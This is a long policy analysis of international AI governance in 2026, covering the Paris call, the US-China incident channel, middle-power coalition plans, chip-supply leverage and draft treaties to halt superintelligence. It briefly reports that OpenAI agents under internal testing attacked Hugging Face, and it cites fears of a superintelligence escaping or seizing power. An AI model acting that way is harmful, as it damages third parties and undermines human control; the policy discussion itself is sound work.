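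Its sponsors have been flexible about what should follow. Stubb told Politico he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. Støre hoped the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, would take it up, because those groups are smaller and more focused. Both remarks come from DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report on the Politico interview. Moving to the G20 would bring the United States and China into the talks and give each of them a say over the text.

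Stubb and Støre held an online meeting on 28 October and issued a joint statement afterwards. Leaders from 31 countries took part, according to a Norwegian government figure cited by the Romanian news site Calea Europeană (2026). This attendance figure does not show that eleven more countries endorsed the September text. Romania, for instance, was not an original signatory, but its foreign minister attended and offered to share expertise in thematic groups.

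### The Paris call

President Emmanuel Macron, who had not signed the September call, held his own meeting on 9 November with about 50 participants, many of them online. The meeting produced the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which both companies and governments make commitments.

Some of these commitments are more specific than anything in the Finnish–Norwegian text. Government.nl's version of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits governments, researchers and developers to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also commit to disclosing what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to setting up ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels and protecting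 them from retaliation.

The drafters softened several of the duties. Developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with their existing practices. They must be able to shut down operations "within their control", which excludes copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, release open-weight models. The signatories also agree to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The promise to protect whistleblowers is firm, but it adds little for Finland, France and the Netherlands, since a 2019 EU directive already requires them to protect people who report breaches of many EU laws.

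It isn't certain who signed the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits one company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The three extra states may have joined overnight, since the declaration was open to new endorsements. But ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the same nine states as attending the meeting, so someone may have confused attendees with signatories. Press reports on the 10th still listed six states.

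The text varies too. In the Dutch version, and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree that results are urgently needed in "verification", transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian version of that sentence omits verification. Such discrepancies would be less likely to persist in a treaty, which has an official text and a depositary, usually a government or the UN, that keeps the list of parties. The discrepancies matter little here because no one will ever have to prove a breach.

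The United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Google and Meta are also missing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), and neither list includes a Chinese developer. The EU, which has binding AI rules of its own, had no official representative at the meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

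The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc observes that it contains no shared risk thresholds. Ministers had promised these thresholds in Seoul two and a half years earlier. The French communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A company that broke its promises could lose customers' trust or attract a regulator's attention, but the other signatories have not committed to respond.

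Britain and Japan have kept to technical cooperation. Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and wants AI to be a leading subject of the G20 in 2027, while Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states might choose different ways of overseeing models. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway, close allies with similar aims, signed a statement on sharing methods for testing advanced AI, among other projects. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) specifies that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law".

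### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two strongest states, the United States and China, have made their own arrangements. After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which is due to meet next by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI in general. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use it, but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

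Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel is close to self-enforcing, because each government would want to hear quickly that a runaway system or an attack was not deliberate. It takes little to maintain and does not restrict what either side is building. But neither government is obliged to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary on an existing line.

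Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, so the public has only Bessent's account.

Bessent described the agreement's scope in three ways in the remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first referred to "any military decisions", then to autonomy in "major military actions", and later to launching a "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the last might cover only the order to begin an attack. He also did not define human involvement, which could mean choosing each target or approving a plan that software then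 carries out.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting. In February 2026 both governments had declined to join a declaration on military AI in Spain, which 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed. The Shenzhen understanding is wider than the 2024 agreement but has no text. It is uncertain how much it would change, since American policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons since 2012. Each state might still keep the promise for its own reasons, because commanders rarely want to lose control of a war. But if one suspected the other of breaking it, they would first have to agree on what they had promised.

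Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and argued that American laboratories must keep their lead in AI because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

### Why both resist binding limits

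The Trump administration objects to international rules in principle. In September 2025, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Aguirre reports that a year later Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, asked the same Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. Trump had rejected any international scheme the day before. In Shenzhen he again opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but acknowledged that AI had "some bad elements" and needed watching.

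The administration objects on practical grounds that a slowdown would give up the lead it thinks American security depends on. That is a stronger argument against slowing down alone than against a limit that also binds China. The relevant worry about a joint limit is that China would keep training models in secret, and how serious that risk is depends on how soon anyone would notice.

China is friendlier to international institutions. It signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations, and says the UN should be central to governing AI. Its objections are about who writes the rules and how they affect countries that are behind. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. It sees American chip controls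 as an example. China could therefore see a cap on frontier models as a way to freeze the American lead, particularly if Bessent is right that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. It has rarely made this argument openly against a specific cap, because no one has formally proposed one to it.

The American and Chinese positions leave the middle powers few options. The United States opposes international control, so it would object to an agreement strong enough to limit frontier models. An agreement written by a small group of like-minded democracies would confirm China's suspicion of exclusive groups. Stubb hopes that the United States and China will come to see guardrails as in their interest. So far, each has accepted them only when the obligations were light and the other accepted them too.

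### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) concludes from this kind of stalemate that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, once governments can no longer ignore the consequences of doing nothing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA he expects a similar pattern in military AI, with repeated fatal mistakes until a catastrophic one forces a rethink, though he would rather governments studied the likely scenarios first.

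Nuclear history gives the argument some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt two conventions, one requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries and one covering emergency assistance. They moved this quickly partly because the IAEA had already written guidelines on both subjects, which few governments had been in a hurry to make binding. If AI follows the same course, the weak forums of 2026 may matter most for the definitions and reporting formats they have ready when governments suddenly want them.

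The Chernobyl conventions were about warning and help. They did not make any state close a reactor, so they are poor evidence that a crisis produces deep commitments. The Covid-19 pandemic counts more strongly against that claim. It killed millions of people, yet governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they left out the details of the most disputed part, on sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them. By then the United States had announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization. A crisis can make governments more afraid of each other as well as of the danger, and if an AI disaster looked like the work of a rival, each side might speed up its AI development.

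Within four months of the Hugging Face attack, leaders had issued the Finnish–Norwegian call and the Paris call, and the United States and China had agreed on a channel for incidents. No government accepted a binding limit on frontier models in any of these. The attack killed nobody, so the response to it can't show what governments would do after a deadly attack.

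## Proposals for a frontier AI coalition led by middle powers

Some researchers and campaigners want middle powers to act before a disaster, without waiting for the United States or China, but they disagree about what a coalition should do. Under the most ambitious plan, members would pressure every country to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every field. Under other plans, members would require companies to test their models in return for access to members' markets, or would pool money to build their own frontier models.

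### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, wrote the most detailed proposal. It builds on an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Middle powers cannot win such a race, and none can stop it alone. Without an agreement, they may have to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins.

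The agreement needs a separate verification framework, a set of limits and checks that would prevent superintelligence if enough states adopted it. The drafters suggest using part of the treaty outlined in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their own clauses are about getting states to join:

1. The agreement takes effect once its signatories have at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population.
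2. Members control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
3. The agreement sets red lines for AI research and attaches a penalty to each. As a state outside the verification framework crosses more of them, members move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.
4. All members impose each penalty together. Outsiders can then predict the response, and any retaliation should fall on the whole coalition.
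5. Members treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases.

The activation clause protects early signatories, who give up nothing and provoke nobody until the group is large enough to matter. After that, the drafters expect a tipping point like the one in the ten-state example. They hope each superpower will eventually see that joining could badly weaken the other, which would leave the last holdout isolated.

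The proposals cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for the trade restrictions. Those treaties limit trade with non-members, but Washington and Moscow supported both, so neither shows that smaller states can use such restrictions against a superpower.

### Who could reach 20% and 20%

The IMF and UN estimate that in 2025 the world had an output of about $117 trillion and a population of about 8.2 billion. A coalition would therefore need a combined output of roughly $23.4 trillion and a combined population of roughly 1.65 billion. The table uses market exchange rates and counts the European Union as one member.

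| Possible members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and India | 21.5% | 23.3% | Yes |
| EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea | 30.1% | 9.3% | No |
| The same six with Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa | 35.5% | 20.6% | Yes |
| India, Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and Türkiye | 20.5% | 26.8% | Yes |

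The EU and India would meet the population and GDP thresholds on their own. A club of rich democracies would easily meet the GDP threshold but have less than half the required population. It could make up the difference without India by recruiting five large developing countries, but would fall short again if any one of them dropped out. If the EU stayed out, India and eight other members would only just reach the GDP threshold.

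Even the simplest combination involves many governments. The EU can restrict trade by a weighted majority of its 27 members, but sanctions need unanimity, so any one member could block sanctions that are supposed to follow automatically from a breach.

The thresholds are also based on GDP and population, which are poor measures of a country's importance to AI. The Montreal Protocol's threshold, by contrast, was based on consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An agreement between the EU and India would include the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, but not the Taiwanese factories that use them or the Korean companies that supply most of the memory for AI chips. The coalition could therefore start imposing penalties before it had the members needed to make them effective.

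### Testing as the price of market access

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr make a less demanding proposal in a commentary for Project Syndicate, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They suggest that Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa, South Korea and the EU's members could require AI companies to accept pre-release testing and independent audits as a condition of market access. Governments would also share testing facilities, jointly fund safety research and set up a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on red lines in time for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

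Together those economies have about 29% of both world GDP and world population, so they would also meet the other proposal's thresholds. The proposals differ in how much the coalition would demand of companies. A company will meet a condition if it would lose less by complying than by giving up the market. Testing might delay a release by a few weeks, whereas a ban on superintelligence would take away what several companies regard as their main purpose. Market access could therefore plausibly secure the tests, but probably not the ban.

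Companies have met smaller demands in some cases and withheld products in others. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, added privacy notices and an age check, and restored the service about a month later. In 2024, Meta decided not to release some of its new models in the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. Even a large market can lose a service if a company thinks the rules are too burdensome or uncertain.

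The EU already has much of the law this approach would need. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations fall into this category by default. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

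A fine of that size would matter, but imposing it takes time, because the Commission has to investigate and hear the company, which can then challenge the decision in court. The analyst Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that the Commission would enforce any rule that a frontier developer found seriously burdensome, because the company would ask the US government to intervene. This doubt has some basis. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to new tariffs. Leicht accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, is well made, but he questions whether the transparency it brings adds much to what a Californian law already requires.

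Leicht also thinks this kind of leverage does not last. European privacy law spread abroad partly because officials wrote it before technology regulation became a major political issue, and companies adapted before opposition could organise. Governments now pay close attention to AI, so the next such law will meet resistance from the start.

Leverage from market access also has a legal gap, because the AI Act covers models that companies place on the European market but not systems that a developer trains and uses only internally. OpenAI's agents were in internal testing when they attacked Hugging Face. A coalition could still refuse a company's commercial products until the company opened its internal models to auditors, but that would demand much more than a test before release.

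### Building capability to gain bargaining weight

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published by an Oxford research group, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio (2025), propose that middle powers build frontier models together. They argue that a state without its own frontier AI must either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose owners can cut it off, or limit its use of AI and fall behind. The partnership's models would give members secure access and, they believe, more weight in negotiations over international rules.

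The economic case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries can share one training bill while each pays for its own use. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These projections may be too low. They imply a cost of about $1.1 billion for a run in 2026, whereas Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5–10 billion. They also leave out researchers' pay and the many experiments developers run between major models.

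The partnership would start far behind the United States in computing capacity. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. In the data they use, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips that October, while the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. The EU has planned five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, which would narrow the gap if American capacity stood still. But American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, compared with about €20 billion in EU commitments.

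According to the proposal, money is not the only thing that matters. The Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral came close to the frontier with less money, and a public project need not chase short-term profit. The proposal also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes foreigners who now work for American companies, so it shows how many might be willing to move, not how many the partnership already has. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes a similar club but suggests pursuing different methods, such as AI for robots, in case the current approach reaches its limits.

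Forethought, a research organisation that also wants to protect middle powers, advises them against joint frontier development because catching up with the United States seems very hard. It prefers that they trade their contribution to chip supply for guaranteed access to American models. One suggestion for stopping the United States from breaking this bargain is to put American data centres somewhere easy to attack. The agreement would then be closer to self-enforcing because both sides would have something to lose. However, it is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to this.

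The multinational developer would also need American chips, a problem the proposal discusses mostly in its notes. The proposal assumes continued access to them and says that ending this dependence would require separate investment in semiconductors. Until then, the United States could delay or stop a project meant to make members less vulnerable to American pressure.

### What middle powers control in chip supply

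Leicht accepts that some middle powers have real leverage in the semiconductor supply chain, but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal". The American company Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC prints the finest details with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals for this process, along with several specialised machines. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, although Micron in the United States also makes some.

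| Asset | Who controls it | How soon its use would be felt | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own computing capacity | Companies and public computing centres | Years, because they must first build it | Tens of billions of dollars, much of it for American chips |
| Access to members' markets | Each government, or the EU | Weeks, if a regulator blocks a service | Local businesses lose the service; US trade retaliation |
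| EU AI Act | European Commission | Months for an order, possibly years for a fine | The same, and legal costs |
| Dutch lithography machines | Dutch government, with US influence | Years for new machines; months if repairs stop | ASML's sales, and harm to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea |
| Japanese chemicals and equipment | Japanese government | Weeks or months, as stocks run out | Lost sales and customers who look elsewhere |
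| Korean memory | South Korean government | Months | Chips are about a quarter of the country's exports |
| Taiwanese manufacturing | Taiwan's government | Weeks or months | Its main industry, and perhaps American protection |

None of these states can direct its leverage precisely at American AI companies. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling new machines, factories in Taiwan and South Korea would be hurt first. The Dutch government would also need to resist American legal pressure, since the machines contain American technology and the US claims legal authority over some exports of such equipment. Taiwan could do the most damage, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it could not easily join the treaty. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which will weaken Taiwan's position over time.

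Cutting chip supply would limit growth without shutting down existing data centres. The United States would keep the roughly three-quarters of computing capacity it already has and could reserve it for the research the coalition wanted to stop. Targeted developers may also learn to use less hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds that American restrictions limited Chinese companies' computing power, but that DeepSeek still released a competitive model by managing memory better and training on synthetic data.

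Recent attempts to exploit positions in chip supply have backfired or achieved little. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Korean factories kept running, their owners found other suppliers, and Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants within days, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. The Nexperia dispute shows that a shortage of even very cheap chips can spread quickly, and that the state trying to exercise control may be the first to back down.

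Another study by Chatham House suggests that a middle power should try to make itself indispensable in one part of the supply chain. That would make its cooperation more valuable, but the state would lose no less by withholding it. It may be safest to use this position to bargain for access, as Forethought recommends, because the state earns money while the bargain holds and loses it only if it has to carry out its threat to withhold cooperation.

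### When the United States withholds access

In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. The following week, officials and AI experts met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss how middle powers could set their own safety rules. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an anonymous adviser who said "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development. The adviser thought this was a reason to build a coalition. Another participant said some employees of American AI companies wanted middle powers to step in because they did not trust their own government to regulate in good faith.

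The suspension exposed a weakness in the market-access plans. A coalition that excludes an American model cuts off its own hospitals, banks and programmers, as the US government did. The threat of exclusion works on a company that wants foreign customers, but it has much less effect on a government that has just shown it will override the company and give up the sales.

It also helps the case for a multinational developer, since foreign customers lost access without having broken any rule. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes a similar dependence on American satellites. The imaging company Planet Labs agreed to a White House request to withhold pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone, so other governments lost an important source of information about a war near some of their borders. Gupta argues that building military AI domestically does not remove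 this dependence, because it still requires foreign chips, models and cloud services.

Middle powers did not confront Washington over the suspension. At the G7 summit in France that month, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and BetaKit says Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. Only five months earlier, in Davos, he had urged middle powers to work together against coercion by great powers. In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* counts 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea, and concludes that middle powers fall back on American arrangements when they have built none of their own.

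In *Locked Down*, an essay published in August, Leicht expects more restrictions of this sort. American officials often reverse such restrictions in part, but usually keep some control. If the United States offers its best models only to trusted partners, each middle power will have a reason to become one, and joining a coalition that threatens American companies would hurt its chances.

### Tariffs and the problem of being singled out

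Trade pressure can undo a technology policy, as it did in Canada in 2025. Canada was about to collect a 3% tax on the digital revenue of large companies, most of them American. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada promised to repeal it, which reopened the talks. In August the United States nevertheless raised its tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%.

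Canada's greater dependence on trade with the United States explains much of this. Its goods exports to the United States are worth nearly a fifth of its GDP, while American goods exports to Canada are worth little more than 1% of American GDP. Canada could hurt particular American industries, but it could not do as much damage to the American economy as the United States could do to Canada's.

Under the anti-superintelligence agreement, members impose penalties jointly to protect themselves from retaliation, but the United States can still choose which of them to punish in return. Suppose ten members each gain 3 from the coalition, and the United States is prepared to inflict total losses of 20. If it spreads those losses evenly, each member loses 2 and is still better off staying. If it threatens one member with the full 20, that member is better off leaving, and the United States can then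 threaten the next.

The other nine could keep the threatened member in by covering 17 of its losses. Each would contribute about 1.9 and still gain from the coalition. The draft's proponents have instead suggested heavy penalties for defectors, and acknowledge that the first version lacks them. In this example, a penalty would have to exceed 17 to keep the member in. The member would then lose heavily whether it stayed or left, and a government that foresaw this would be unlikely to sign.

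Compensation seems the better remedy, though a group would have to agree on it in advance. A 2023 EU law lets the bloc retaliate collectively when another country uses trade to coerce a member. However, investigation, voting and negotiation under that law can take months, whereas Canada gave way in two days.

### Protection and divided interests

Money also cannot replace a military ally. The United States has tens of thousands of troops in Japan and South Korea, leads NATO, which protects the Netherlands, and sells Taiwan most of its weapons. These four places have the strongest positions in chip supply, and all of them depend for their defense on the country they would be trying to restrain. India depends less on the United States but has much less influence over advanced chips.

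Middle powers also disagree about what they want from AI. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the category could include most G20 members other than the United States and China, which would group Indonesia and Saudi Arabia with Canada. Some of these governments worry mainly about losing control of AI, while others worry mainly about being denied access to it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India, and describes how such states delay decisions, side with different powers on different questions and act as brokers between rival sets of rules. These tactics keep their options open, and a treaty that fixes penalties in advance would remove most of those options.

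Britain did not sign the Finnish–Norwegian call and has so far kept to technical cooperation. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help coordinate other middle powers and could become a leader on AI security.

Negotiations over military AI suggest how much support a group may lose when neither superpower takes part. More than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the statement from the first summit on the subject in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the second summit's statement, including the United States but not China. Both superpowers declined to join the third summit's declaration, made in Spain, which had 40 endorsements by late February 2026, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute. More states may have signed later, and three summits are too few to establish a cause. RSIS thinks the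 forum can remain useful because middle powers started it. However, the summits produced only political statements, and governments would probably be more reluctant to join a treaty that could commit them to an embargo.

Leicht calls the anti-superintelligence design an "all-in strategy" that offers no way out and rewards members for defecting. He considers it honest about what it would take to stop the superpowers, but thinks such a varied group could not be persuaded to adopt it. He also fears that campaigning for it would discredit safety advocates, because middle-power governments would see them as sacrificing national interests and Americans would see an attempt to regulate their economy from abroad. He wants advocates to help these countries defend themselves against misuse of AI and the loss of jobs and income to foreign companies.

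The proponents reply that the coalition depends on governments sincerely believing that superintelligence threatens them. A leader who joined for a modest diplomatic advantage would be easy to persuade to defect, but no trade concession could make up for the loss of independence to a leader who expected even the best outcome to end in American domination of the world. This is a fair answer to the objection that members would be tempted to defect, but proponents would still have to persuade enough governments of an outcome that experts dispute.

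### The self-defence claim and the risk of war

The last clause, which would let members use force if sanctions failed, has a weak legal basis. The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, but Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers think a state may also act just before an attack, often relying on an American formula from the 1840s under which the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time to deliberate. Training a dangerous model is not an attack, and its developers may not intend one. Even if the danger were very great, a coalition that had spent months escalating sanctions would struggle to show that it had no time to deliberate.

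Members could not solve this by agreeing on a wider definition among themselves, because their treaty would not bind outsiders and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted the limits, and a state that refused to join the AI agreement would not have accepted any.

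In the closest precedent, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981 and said it had acted to stop Iraq from building a bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. The threat was not immediate because the reactor had not yet started operating, but the threat from an AI project that a coalition could still stop would probably not be immediate either.

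Supporters of a wider right of self-defence argue that the speed and scale of the danger make the old test useless, since nobody could defend themselves after a superintelligence had escaped or seized power. *Article XII* of a parallel draft treaty likewise argues that self-defence against superintelligence may require pre-emptive action. Its reasoning is stronger as a proposal for changing the law than as a description of current law. A state could also abuse this wider right by using an unproven claim about a rival's AI research to justify an attack.

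Great powers might use force even when it is illegal. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states will sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres rather than let it develop superintelligence alone. That forecast concerns rivals of comparable strength. Of the middle powers, Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, but a European attack on an American data centre would also be an attack on the ally that protects most of Europe. A secret cyberattack would be less dramatic, but it could still start a war if the victim traced it or blamed the wrong country.

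The proponents hope that economic pressure alone will be enough if the coalition forms early. If it forms late, they think severe sanctions could at least slow the superpowers' projects while middle powers strengthen their military deterrence. They accept that a government which believes superintelligence is within reach may endure complete economic isolation for a chance at total victory. Sanctions are therefore most likely to work before the danger is obvious, when few middle-power governments would accept the economic losses from imposing them.

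## Proposals for a frontier AI agreement that includes the United States and China

A middle-power coalition would have to force limits on the two countries whose companies build most frontier models. If the United States and China agreed on limits, each government could impose them on its own companies by law. But no higher authority could enforce the agreement, since each country can veto any Security Council order against itself, so each would have to monitor the other and respond to violations in time.

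### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

The most restrictive proposal is a draft agreement of fifteen articles from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It would stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers had learned to control it, which might take decades. The middle-power coalition might borrow the draft's verification rules.

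The draft bans new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in mid-2025, took about three times that many to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft lets people keep using existing models but not retrain them extensively.

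Governments would also have 120 days to move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters calculate that they would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a group below this threshold could not easily carry out a banned run.

That calculation would soon be out of date if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after about two and a half years, one chip could do what 16 do now. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

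An Executive Council, initially consisting only of the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. It could amend the text for every party, while parties outside the council could only recommend changes. A middle power that joined would therefore give up its usual right to decline an amendment.

A government accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. If it found a breach, it could demand that the state surrender chips, or call for sanctions. But the draft does not require an accused council member to abstain, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites.

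Article XII gets around this veto by letting any party act alone, by sabotage or even military attack, while the others promise not to retaliate. That threat might deter a small state. Between two nuclear powers, an attack on a data centre could start a catastrophic war, so the injured side's threat to resume its own AI development would be more credible. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on the same threat of resumption under the INF treaty and START.

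Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready for such an agreement. They sketch a hypothetical route that begins with a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Secure communication channels, confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs would follow. The United States and China would negotiate binding limits only after these steps, while testing ways to verify them. The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 would fit the early part of this route.

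### Chips in return for inspection

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) starts from national regulation. Governments would require developers to notify them of the largest training runs, at first those above 10²⁶ operations, and later to obtain approval before training or releasing a model. An International AI Agency would align these national rules, check that governments applied them and help spread AI's benefits. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

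The scheme resembles the bargain in nuclear trade, where buyers must accept inspections, but it has fewer suppliers to coordinate. According to Belfield, each type of item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies. Governments would first give each chip a unique number and record it in a registry. They would then track changes of owner and audit samples, and later add security features to the chips.

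Exclusion from chip imports could put real pressure on most countries. It would work less well against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, although American developers depend on factories in Taiwan. China already faces American export controls and is building its own supply chain. For China, certified access would be more of a reward than a threat, but offering it would require the United States to relax controls that it tightened as recently as November 2026.

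Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of his plan. China would have little reason to open its data centres while its rivals pooled theirs. American regulation has weakened since he wrote. He relied partly on President Biden's executive order requiring developers to report very large training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

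### A pause that depends on test results

The conditional AI safety treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would let development continue until a model looked too dangerous. Earlier proposals reviewed in the paper suggested compute thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Under the treaty, government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test models above it at intervals during training. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to ensure that the developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

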